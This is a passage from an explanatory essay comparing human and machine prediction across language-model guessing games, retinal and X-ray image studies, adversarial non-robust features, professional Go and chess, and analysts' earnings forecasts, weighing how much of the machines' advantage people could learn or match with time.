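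The sum over 50,000 tokens is too long, so the researchers estimated it from a small sample. They showed participants the right token beside one drawn from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and asked how likely each was. Because the model draws common continuations much more often than rare ones, they divided each ratio by the model's probability for the token it drew. They pooled different people's answers, on the doubtful assumption that everyone assigns the same probabilities.

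Fifty-four people took part, and the estimated human perplexity was worse than GPT-2 small's. This estimate is unreliable. The small sample tends to make any predictor look better than it is, by up to half a bit in the researchers' tests. On the other hand, participants could choose only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring confusing. People who understand a text well but express their confidence badly would also score poorly. The first game is simpler and gives stronger evidence.

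### How fair the games were

In the first game, the humans and the models saw the same preceding text, and the score depended on what the writer had written. The models might have memorised some of the passages, but the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models were almost equally accurate on text they had trained on and text withheld from training. Shlegeris and colleagues describe no time limit. The most persistent players spent roughly five hours on 500 guesses, or about 36 seconds per guess.

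Training was much less equal. Few players knew how the models' software divides words into tokens, so a player could think of the right word and still enter the wrong piece of it. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. The narrowing may overstate the players' difficulty with tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, which the models know well. Fabien Roger, who ran the second experiment, later commented under the blog post that the original results were "slightly overstated". He remained confident that even the smallest models in practical use predict much better than people.

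Other commenters thought the comparison did not measure human ability at all. One argued that the brain constantly predicts what it will see and hear, and may predict words very well even if people can't turn those predictions into typed guesses or percentages. He suggested that an equivalent test of GPT-3 would attach it to a robot that looked at a screen and moved a mouse, and give it almost no practice. Another commenter replied that the Go program AlphaGo would also struggle if it had to see the board and move the stones, yet nobody doubts that it plays better than people.

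A third commenter, Matthew Barnett, proposed a different test, in which a model reaches human level when judges can no longer distinguish long passages it has written from human ones. The researchers answered that they wanted to compare people and models on the objective the models had trained on, not on the quality of their writing. That is a reasonable aim, and the experiments achieve it. But they don't show whether a person with years of practice could do better, and on that question the objection about training is strong.

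The games also show that a good predictor may have little general ability. GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than people do and was much worse at reasoning. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probabilities over everything somebody might have written, including odd spellings and clumsy phrases. One player, who was right about 20% of the time, listed some near misses where he had followed the meaning but scored nothing, such as guessing "deserved" instead of "earned" and "drive" instead of "dedication".

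### What practice and unlimited time would change

There is little evidence on how much practice helps. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%, about the same as everyone else's. But five hours of practice is very little compared with the years that a chess or Go professional spends training. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

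In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models predict words better than readers do because they train on far more text, remember more of it, and keep the whole current passage available. These differences help show what more time could change for a human. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Readers who have never learned where Elvis Presley was born will not predict "Tupelo". Someone halfway through a long Russian novel may have forgotten a minor character whose name is about to reappear.

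A person who could only reflect would gain something from rereading the passage, but could not work out "Tupelo" by thinking. A person with the training data could look it up. Reading 15 trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 114,000 years without a break, and after that a good index would make up for a poor memory. For each new passage, the person could find similar sentences and count how they continued. All three of the models' advantages would then largely disappear. The person would still have to weigh thousands of small clues about style to decide between "earned" and "deserved". Much of that is counting, and a person who did enough of it would be close to executing a model by hand. The models therefore probably won mostly because of how much data they were trained on and how much of it they retained, though nobody has tested a person under anything like these conditions.

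The models used in the two games are now outdated. Oh and Linzen report that, until about 2022, models that predicted text better also better predicted which words slow readers down. Since then the relationship has reversed, because newer models assign high probabilities to words that readers do not expect. When a passage repeats an earlier one, for instance, these models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them less accurately. Researchers who want to model ordinary readers now have to consider limiting the model's memory.

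### Predicting writers and being limited to their ability

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the training objective does not prevent a language model from becoming more capable than the people who wrote its training text, because the text records many things that its writers did not have to predict. For example, the results section of a scientific paper reports measurements that the researchers got by running an experiment, and a news story reports what happened that day. The writers only had to copy down these outcomes, but a model predicting the text has to anticipate them.

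One of his examples is a web page that lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. The writer could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right reads 8,633 first and must factorise it to predict the primes, which becomes extremely hard as the numbers grow. Similarly, a writer makes a slip without trying, but a model would need to know a good deal about the writer to predict it.

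The argument shows that the objective keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the level of the people who wrote the text, but not that training will get a model there. Reviewers on the forum LessWrong objected to the post's title because a fact about the training task doesn't establish what kind of system the training produces. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models will not factorise large numbers in this way. One reviewer added in 2024 that the question was losing its practical importance, because developers had begun to train models on much more than predicting human text.

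Getting the hardest predictions right may also improve a model's average very little. GPT-J's perplexity of 12 corresponds to about 3.6 bits per token. If one token in a thousand reported an experimental result, and a predictor could save 3 bits on each of those, its average would improve by only 0.003 bits per token. A model could gain much more by predicting commas slightly better. The noise ceiling will also make some of the outcomes impossible to predict. The models in the guessing games predicted better than people, but knowledge of facts and style is enough to explain that, without any ability to foresee experiments.

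It is also easier for a model to predict better than the writer of a text than to predict better than a person with unlimited time. The person who typed the list of primes may have spent a few seconds on each line, but someone with unlimited time could factorise any number on it by trying every possible divisor. No calculation from the text alone is sure to yield a measurement, however, so a patient person or a model would have to predict it by finding a pattern in earlier experiments.

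## Patterns that experts had missed: eye photographs and Go

People can study the same kind of record for a whole career and miss a pattern that a model later finds in it. Once someone points the pattern out, they might learn it easily and be able to use it without the machine. "People had not found it", "people cannot learn it" and "people cannot use it unaided" are separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

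The sexing of day-old chicks shows how much these claims can differ. The task was reputed to be very difficult, and the professionals had many years of experience. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) recount in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that researchers then identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices. The novices were soon doing as well as the professionals, so the hard part seems to have been finding the feature.

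### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to check for disease. The photograph shows the blood vessels, the fovea (a small pit that provides sharp vision) and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Specialists knew of no way to tell from it whether the patient was a man or a woman.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on about 1.78 million photographs from 284,335 patients. Most came from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large British health study. On new patients, the networks could tell a man's eye from a woman's in 97 of every 100 pairs (an AUC of 0.97), and their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average.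 Always guessing the average age would have been off by 7.1 years.

Other traits were harder to predict. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and estimates of body mass index were only slightly better than guessing the average. The AUC for a heart attack or similar event within five years was 0.70, against 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator. The test patients had only 150 such events, so either method could be better.

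Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks to find out which parts of the photographs held the information. These networks produce attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. Ophthalmologists examined the maps without knowing which trait each belonged to. The maps for age, smoking and blood pressure highlighted the blood vessels, while those for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. Such maps don't show which features of the highlighted areas matter. They also came from weaker networks than the ones that reached 0.97, and the stronger networks may have used other information as well.

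Specialists had little reason to search eye photographs for signs of sex, because the patient's file already records it. Their failure to find any is therefore weaker evidence about human limits than a failure after long effort would be. But most ophthalmologists have seen a great many photographs of patients whose sex they knew, and they seem to have learned nothing from them about how men's and women's eyes differ. Delavari and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked which was the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, which is about the same as guessing and as the 52.0% scored by 31 people with no experience of such photographs.

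### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues then used a network to find features that people could look for. They trained it on 3,306 photographs and used software to alter other photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "more male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures and a set of attention maps, they listed 14 possible differences to measure. Nine were confirmed in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine were confirmed again in another 400. In men's eyes, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

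The differences are small. The largest, in the number of branching points, was 0.30 standard deviations. If the counts for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, someone who always picked the eye with more branching points would be right about 58% of the time.

All participants then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, made up of a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with the answers. Afterwards the ophthalmologists chose correctly in 65.9% of pairs and the non-experts in 66.2%. Both groups had scored higher during the practice (74% and 80%), so some of what they learned may have depended on constant feedback.

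The percentage of correct pairs measures the same thing as AUC, so these scores can be compared with the network's. The network that suggested the features had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. In fifteen minutes, people had learned to match most of that network's performance without its help, though they were still far below 0.97.

An earlier attempt at teaching was less successful. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained a network that classified 82.9% of photographs correctly by sex, then tried to explain how it did so. Colleagues had suggested explanations ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. One idea was that women's retinas might have a mottled pattern, because each of a woman's cells switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. The researchers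 tested this on 36 photographs of people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome. The network still classified 33 of the photographs as female, so the researchers rejected the idea. They then moved a grey square across each photograph to see where covering the image changed the result. This led them to the angle between certain vessels near the optic disc, which tends to be narrower in women.

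They made this into an online quiz with a tutorial, 50 practice photographs with answers and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%. The top scores may just be luck. With 50 photographs, chance alone spreads scores by about 7 percentage points (one standard deviation), so if all 210 people had a true ability of 54%, the luckiest would probably have scored over 70%.

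| Predictor | Training | Score for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 photographs | AUC 0.97 |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 photographs | AUC 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Ophthalmologists | None | 51.6% of pairs |
| Ophthalmologists | 15-minute lesson | 65.9% of pairs |
| Non-experts | 15-minute lesson | 66.2% of pairs |
| Network of Dieck and colleagues | 70% of the UK Biobank photographs | 82.9% of single photographs |
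| Quiz participants | Tutorial and 50 practice photographs | 54% of single photographs |

Judging a single photograph is harder than choosing between two. Under the same bell-curve assumption, choosing correctly in 66% of pairs corresponds to judging about 61% of single photographs correctly, which is still better than the quiz participants did.

Features that people can name predict better when a formula combines them. Yamashita and colleagues measured about 40 properties of the vessels, the optic disc and the colour around it, and a regression on the useful ones scored 77.9%. Dieck and colleagues describe this figure as an AUC, while Delavari and colleagues describe it as an accuracy. Testing 40 properties on one dataset will turn up some differences by chance, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, the result resembles the success of Goldberg's simple formulas with the psychiatric patients.

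Dieck and colleagues suspect that their network also used features that nobody has identified, and perhaps some that people could not conceive of. The evidence supports unidentified features much better than inconceivable ones. Larger training sets account for a good part of the networks' lead. With 84,743 photographs, for instance, the network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reached an AUC of 0.93. A person with unlimited time could also study that many photographs and measure the vessels in them. Even looking at all 1.78 million photographs used by Poplin and colleagues, for ten seconds each, would take only about 206 days without sleep. The people in these studies had at most a short lesson and some practice, so nobody knows how much they could have improved.

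### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) studied whether networks could predict patients' self-reported race, for which radiologists know of no reliable sign in an X-ray. In the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. The AUC was 0.91 for hand X-rays, and 0.84 for mammograms when the network combined all of a patient's images. Nobody has yet found an equivalent of the vessel angles that would explain these predictions.

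The researchers tried to explain the result with factors that vary between racial groups and might show up in an image. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 at best, breast density 0.54, and the diseases on the patient's record 0.61 at best. When they removed bone density information from the chest X-rays, the AUC was still 0.94 or higher.

The researchers also degraded the images. One kind of filter kept only fine edges, and another kept only broad areas of light and dark. They also reduced the resolution, cropped the images, added noise and covered parts of the body. The networks could still predict race from these images, and no single region or level of detail accounted for the result. This makes the pattern hard to teach, because there is no one place to tell a radiologist to look.

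The networks may instead have detected the hospital or the scanner. Suppose one hospital treats mostly Black patients and its machine leaves a slightly darker border on its images. A network could then predict race from the border, without any information about the body. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes real cases of this kind of shortcut, in which models that appeared to predict COVID-19 or pneumonia had partly learned where each X-ray came from. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart could predict age and sex at other institutions, but their predictions of race did not carry over well. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the groups.

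Tests at other hospitals count against this explanation for chest X-rays. Banerjee and colleagues trained networks on one hospital's images and tested them on another's, and the AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98. For chest CT scans it fell from 0.96 to 0.87 at one hospital and 0.90 at another, so part of that result may have been specific to the first hospital. The same concern applies to the eye studies, where the automatically built network classified 86.5% of UK Biobank photographs correctly but only 78.6% of 252 photographs from another clinic. But most of the fall came from patients with disease at the fovea. In healthy eyes the network was right 85.4% of the time, which suggests it had not simply learned the quirks of one set of cameras.

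The X-ray researchers worried less about race prediction itself than about its effect on diagnosis. They trained a network only to detect disease, then found that its internal numbers could also be used to predict race, with an AUC of 0.86. If a diagnostic system used this information and made more mistakes with Black patients as a result, a radiologist would be unable to tell from the same images.

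### Patterns that mean nothing to a person

Some predictive patterns may be impossible to see even when a person knows exactly where they are. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. An altered photograph of a dog looks the same as the original to a person, but the network classifies it as a cat. Many researchers had regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alteration changes patterns that do help to distinguish cats from dogs. They call these patterns non-robust features.

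Let *x* be an image and *y* its label, +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature *f*(*x*) is any number calculated from the image. The feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

which means that it tends to be higher for cats than for dogs. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

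A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails when the opponent interferes.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be invisible and still predict almost perfectly. Each image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. In photographs of cats, each pixel is on average 0.01 lighter or darker than usual, in a fixed pattern, and in photographs of dogs the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a single pixel is almost worthless as a clue. But a program can add up every pixel's difference from its usual brightness, reversing the sign for pixels that are darker in cats. This total averages 10,000 × 0.01, or +100, for cats and −100 for dogs. Its standard deviation is only 0.2 × √10,000, or 20, so its sign is wrong for fewer than one in a million images. An opponent could turn a cat's +100 into −100 by shifting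 every pixel 0.02 towards the dog pattern, and nobody looking at the picture would notice. The effect would be weaker in real photographs, because neighbouring pixels vary together.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by altering photographs so that a network misclassified them, then labelling each one with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the labels look like nonsense, with dogs labelled as cats. A new network trained only on these images still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, even though the only useful information in its training data was in the tiny alterations. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that Ilyas and colleagues also removed the non-robust features from a training set. Networks trained on what remained were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

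Someone who studied the mislabelled collection by eye would learn the wrong lesson from it, however long they looked. With arithmetic, they could find the pattern and use it without a machine, though they would still not see a cat in it. In the made-up example, averaging a few thousand photographs of each animal, pixel by pixel, would reveal the pattern. Applying it to a new photograph would take 10,000 additions, or about 28 hours at ten seconds each.

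Researchers disagree about how much this theory explains. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed the machine's label for certain adversarial images well above chance, so people can detect some of these patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no predictive feature and only exploit blind spots in one network. No one has shown that the patterns for sex in the retina or race in X-rays are non-robust features, though the race pattern resembles one because it is spread across the whole image.

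### Sixty-six years of professional Go

Go players, unlike ophthalmologists, had been trying as hard as they could to find useful patterns. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Both can see the whole board, every game has a clear result, and professionals make a living by winning. The best programs rely on predicting the winner. A value network estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position, and the program uses these estimates to choose between moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

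*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. It scored each move using KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. The score is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which the move lowers the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. For example, if KataGo's choice gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the move scores 97.

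The quality of Go play hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, and then rose sharply. Familiar moves improved by an average of 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, the gains could add up to very roughly 18 percentage points.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first move to depart from all recorded games scored 0.61 points lower, on average, than familiar moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09. The earlier gap may help explain why generations of players missed so much. Experimenting usually made a player's position worse, so each player had good reason to stick to tradition, even though it had flaws. A system trained in 2015 to imitate professionals would have copied those flaws.

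Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, but Shin and colleagues give several reasons to think they did more than that:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised the right replies.
- Players' replies improved even just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line.

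The players could therefore learn at least some of what the programs had found, and could use it at the board without help. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that seeing how a program reasons helped them. However, the improvement was measured with KataGo, and the players had probably trained with similar programs, so some of the gain could reflect a shared style, although such programs do beat every human player. There was also no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so the timing is strong but not conclusive evidence that AI caused the improvement.

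It is harder to say how much people still miss. In *A ceiling for human expertise*, Gavin notes that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that trained only by playing against itself, chose the same move as professionals about half the time at best. He infers that the best players choose a worse move at least half the time, and that experts in messier fields probably do no better. But a different move is not always a mistake, since two moves may be almost equally good. Gavin also concedes that treating the moves in a game as independent seriously weakens his argument. Shin and colleagues measured how much worse the human moves were, which is more informative than how often they differed from the program's.

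### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

Go players worked out for themselves what to learn from the programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract specific chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

For each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a weaker alternative. They then looked for sets of weights that, applied to the network's internal numbers, gave a higher total along the better line, and treated each set as a possible concept. A later version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares finding a useful concept to finding a needle in a haystack. The researchers kept concepts that another network could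 learn from examples and that did not seem to come up in human games.

Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. The average rose from 24% to about 47%.

All four improved, but the study was very small. The percentages would fit tests of 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest improvement may have been one more correct answer. Each test used different puzzles, so the later ones may have been easier, and practice alone may have helped. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, which is a much better standard than a panel of human experts but still not the result of a game.

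Grandmasters have spent most of their lives on a game with an enormous literature, yet at the start they solved only about a quarter of these puzzles. After seeing a small number of solutions, they solved nearly half. They had mostly lacked someone to show them which positions to study. A patient player working alone would have had to pick those positions out of an almost endless supply, without knowing there was anything in them to find.

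## Company earnings: analysts against models

Financial analysts get the regular feedback that clinicians and bail judges lack. An analyst at a bank or broker follows a group of companies and publishes forecasts of each one's earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). The analyst can revise a forecast for weeks or months until the company announces the figure, and then everyone can see how far off the forecast was.

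If an analyst forecasts $2.10 and the company earns $2.00, the error is +$0.10, or +5%. Researchers average these errors to measure bias, so a positive average means the forecasts were too optimistic. They average the squared errors to measure accuracy, because high and low forecasts would otherwise cancel out. Earnings are hard to predict by either measure. In *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), a forecast that repeated the previous year's figure was off by 34% in the median case.

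### Two thousand decision trees

*Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) compared analysts' earnings forecasts for American companies between 1986 and 2019 with those of a narrow model. Each month the model received a company's last reported earnings, its share price and returns, 67 financial ratios, and four measures of the wider economy, such as unemployment. It also received the analysts' forecasts.

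The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts companies by a series of yes-or-no tests. In one example from the paper, the first test is whether past earnings per share, on a standardised scale, are below 0.051. A tree that stopped there would predict 6 cents for the companies below that threshold and 73 cents for the rest, because those were the average earnings of the two groups in the training data. Further tests split each group again, up to seven times. A single tree can easily fit random quirks in its data, so the forest averages 2,000 trees, each grown from a different random 1% of the sample. For most forecasts, the sample was the preceding year's data, so that the forest used only what was known at the time.

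With seven tests in each tree, working out one forecast by hand would take about 39 hours at ten seconds per test.

| How far ahead | Forest's mean squared error | Analysts' mean squared error | Analysts' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.076 | 0.081 | +$0.028 |
| 2 quarters | 0.094 | 0.102 | +$0.053 |
| 3 quarters | 0.121 | 0.132 | +$0.072 |
| 1 year | 0.670 | 0.686 | +$0.154 |
| 2 years | 1.897 | 2.009 | +$0.384 |

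The forest was more accurate at every horizon, but its squared error was only 2% to 8% lower than the analysts'. Two years ahead, the square root of that error was about $1.38 a share for the forest and $1.42 for the analysts. Companies earned $1.39 a share on average, so both were often badly wrong.

The forest also had a large advantage in information, because it was given the analysts' forecasts. These were its most important input, ahead of past earnings and the share price. Van Binsbergen and colleagues conclude that analysts know things about companies that are not in the public figures, and that the forest did better by combining this knowledge with those figures and correcting the analysts' bias.

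Two years later, the same journal published a critique. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, report that the original study had a look-ahead bias, meaning its predictions had used information from after the forecast date. When they removed the bias, the trading profits reported in the original study disappeared. They also found that linear models, which are weighted sums like Goldberg's formulas, forecast as accurately as the forest, whereas van Binsbergen and colleagues had found linear models to be worse than the analysts.

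The critique weakens the case for the forest. The leak may have improved the accuracy figures in the table as well as the trading results, so the forest's true lead over analysts could be smaller. If a weighted sum does equally well, the forest probably found no pattern in earnings that a person would struggle to understand.

### Subtracting the optimism

In the original study, van Binsbergen and colleagues mainly wanted to measure analysts' bias before earnings were announced, when the analysts' actual error could not yet be calculated. They subtracted the forest's forecast from the analysts' forecast and divided by the share price, so that companies with different share prices could be compared. If analysts forecast $2.10, the forest forecasts $2.00 and the share costs $50, the estimated bias is 0.2% of the price. The method depends on the forest itself being unbiased, and its average errors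 were close to zero.

A model can beat a biased analyst without knowing anything the analyst doesn't. Imagine an analyst whose forecasts are 5% too high on average, and whose errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A model with no private information is right on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 7 points. Mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, which gives

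analyst: 5² + 8² = 89

model: 7² = 49

The analyst's mean squared error is 40 higher than the model's. If the analyst lowers every forecast by the average error of 5 points, the mean squared error falls by 25, to 64. That closes 63% of the gap, although the analyst has learned nothing new about any company. An analyst with better private information might have a standard deviation of only 6 points. With the same average error, that analyst's mean squared error would be 61, which is still worse than the model's 49, but the correction would reduce it to 36.

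The same calculation on the table's figures for real analysts shows that subtracting their average error would close about 16% of the gap at one quarter, 35% at two quarters and 47% at three. At one and two years it would close the whole gap, because the analysts' mean squared errors would fall to 0.662 and 1.862, slightly below the forest's.

These corrections use averages for the whole period, which an analyst at the time would have had to estimate from earlier years. The bias persisted enough to make this feasible, but it rose sharply during the internet bubble and the financial crisis, when a correction based on quieter years would have been too small.

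Someone who could only reflect might suspect that analysts were too optimistic, but would need records of their past errors to calculate by how much. The estimated bias was larger for small companies, for companies with volatile share prices and for those whose shares had recently done badly, so a person could refine the calculation by sorting the errors into such groups and averaging each one by hand. This could remove most or all of the machine's advantage at the longer horizons. For forecasts one quarter ahead, most of the gap would remain. Closing it would take a weighted sum of many financial ratios, which a person could also fit by hand, given enough time.

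More thought would not fix every pattern in analysts' errors. Economists often test forecasters by checking whether their revisions predict their errors. If analysts raise a forecast from $2.00 to $2.10 and such companies typically go on to earn $2.15, the analysts are reacting too weakly to good news. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) applied this kind of test to three types of model trained to predict earnings and found that they also failed it, often in similar ways to analysts. The study attributes the models' failures to regularisation, a standard part of training that weakens a model's response to its data so that it does not fit noise. When data are noisy, a cautious forecast can be more accurate overall even though its errors are partly predictable, so a person with unlimited time would still have good reason to keep some of that caution.

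### Optimism on purpose

Analysts may know that their published forecasts are too high. They rely on company managers for information and may lose their goodwill by publishing a gloomy forecast. Van Binsbergen and colleagues discuss earlier research that points to incentives, though they take no position on what causes the bias. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki argued that analysts start with high forecasts, lower them as the earnings announcement approaches and finish slightly below actual earnings. The company can then beat expectations and sell new shares after the good news. Scherbina found that when more analysts stop updating their forecasts for a company, its earnings tend to disappoint, which suggests that some analysts with bad news prefer not to publish it.

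Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that, long before an earnings announcement, companies issued more shares when analysts were unusually optimistic compared with the random forest. The researchers think managers recognise the optimism and take advantage of it. If managers can recognise it, some analysts probably can too.

Published forecasts may therefore understate how well analysts can predict. A better test would pay them only for the accuracy of private forecasts. The problem also affects any system trained to imitate published forecasts. A model of Goldberg's clinicians could improve on them because it averaged out their inconsistency, but a model of analysts would keep optimism that most of them share.

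Shared errors also limit how much averaging can help. *Experts' earning forecasts*, which covers American, European and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004, found that analysts' errors were 3 to 10 times larger than the differences between their forecasts. It also reports herding, in which analysts publish forecasts close to those already announced. Suppose the typical error is 3 units and the forecasts for a company have a standard deviation of 1 unit. Of the squared error of 9, 8 is shared by all the analysts and 1 is individual. Averaging ten analysts whose individual errors are independent reduces the individual part to 0.1, so the typical error falls only from 3 to √8.1, or about 2.85. Averaging helped Goldberg's clinicians much more, because more of their error was individual.

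Choosing the best analysts may not help either. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) examined about 460,000 forecasts by 2,810 analysts of American companies between 2012 and 2019. For each company, year and horizon, it shuffled the errors at random among the analysts, then compared the resulting track records with the real ones. The most accurate real analysts did no better than the luckiest analysts in the shuffled data, and at longer horizons they did slightly worse. This gives little sign of an elite whose methods a model's designer could copy, though analysts as a group may still be skilled, since the test only compares them with one another.

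### What analysts add

Analysts do better against models when the results are due soon. *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* tested a neural network that processes a company's past figures in sequence. For annual earnings, the network's forecasts were about 1% too low in the median case, while the analysts' were 13.5% too high. For quarterly earnings, the analysts' forecasts were still 7.1% too high, but they were more precise than the network's. Correcting their bias would probably have widened the analysts' lead. Perhaps they knew of recent news that was not yet in the accounts.

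*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared analysts with a model at predicting share returns rather than earnings, using the prices that analysts expect shares to reach. The task differs, but it involves the same profession and much of the same information. The model did better when information was clear but there was a lot of it, while analysts did better when a company was in financial distress or owned many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, where knowledge of the particular business and industry matters more.

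IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) describes a version of the model that also used the analysts' forecasts as inputs. This combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, leaving analysts ahead in about 42% of cases. It also beat the model without human input in most years. It made far fewer extreme errors.

Some of the model's success may again come from correcting analysts' optimism. *The Excess Returns of "Quality" Stocks* (2016) found that analysts' one-year price targets between 2003 and 2012 implied returns about 8 percentage points too high on average. A model trained on actual returns would be unlikely to repeat that error.

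The model did best when there was a large amount of clear information to read. Reading it is mainly a matter of time, so a human without a deadline should catch up most easily there. Cao and colleagues also found that analysts caught up with the machines once "alternative data" (data from outside company reports, such as card payments or satellite images) became available, provided their employers had built up AI capabilities. Those analysts had better tools and more information, so their progress doesn't show what extra time alone would achieve.

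### A language model reads the accounts

Finance has come closest to testing human-like reasoning against a specialised predictor by comparing a general language model with a narrow model. The general model has no special training in forecasting earnings, and it can explain its analysis in words much as an analyst would. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 financial statements in a standard format, with the company names removed, and asked it to predict whether earnings would rise or fall. It received no news or description of the business.

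CXO Advisory's *AIs for Financial Statement Analysis?* reports that GPT-4 was correct 60% of the time and analysts 53%. The financial statements covered 15,401 companies between 1968 and 2023, and analysts' forecasts were available for 3,152 of them. Kim and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 was about as accurate as a state-of-the-art narrow model trained for the task. If that is right, ordinary reasoning about a set of accounts can extract nearly all the information that a specialised model can.

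The analysts' 53% is hard to interpret because analysts forecast amounts, and the researchers counted any forecast above last year's earnings as predicting a rise. An analyst who correctly expects earnings to fall by 3% but adds 5% to every forecast would be counted as predicting a rise. Deliberate optimism could therefore explain some of the gap here too.

A larger problem is that Nikolaev withdrew the study's latest version in February 2025. The publisher of a policy brief on the same work, *Large language models and the future of financial analysis*, has also temporarily withdrawn it for revision at the author's request. In October 2025 Nikolaev withdrew a different paper by the same three researchers, *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), on using ChatGPT to summarise company reports, because a co-author had tried and failed to reproduce its main results. That reason applies only to the second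 paper and doesn't show that the earnings results are wrong. But until a new version appears or others reproduce those results, the 60% and the tie with the narrow model are weak evidence.

GPT-4 might also have remembered some of the answers, because it was trained on text written after most of the earnings in the study had been announced. Kim and colleagues reported that its accuracy did not come from memory, and removing the company names should have made recall harder. However, an exact set of figures can identify a company almost as well as its name. GPT-4 had probably also read decades of research on which accounting patterns precede a fall in earnings, much of it unavailable to an analyst working in 1985.

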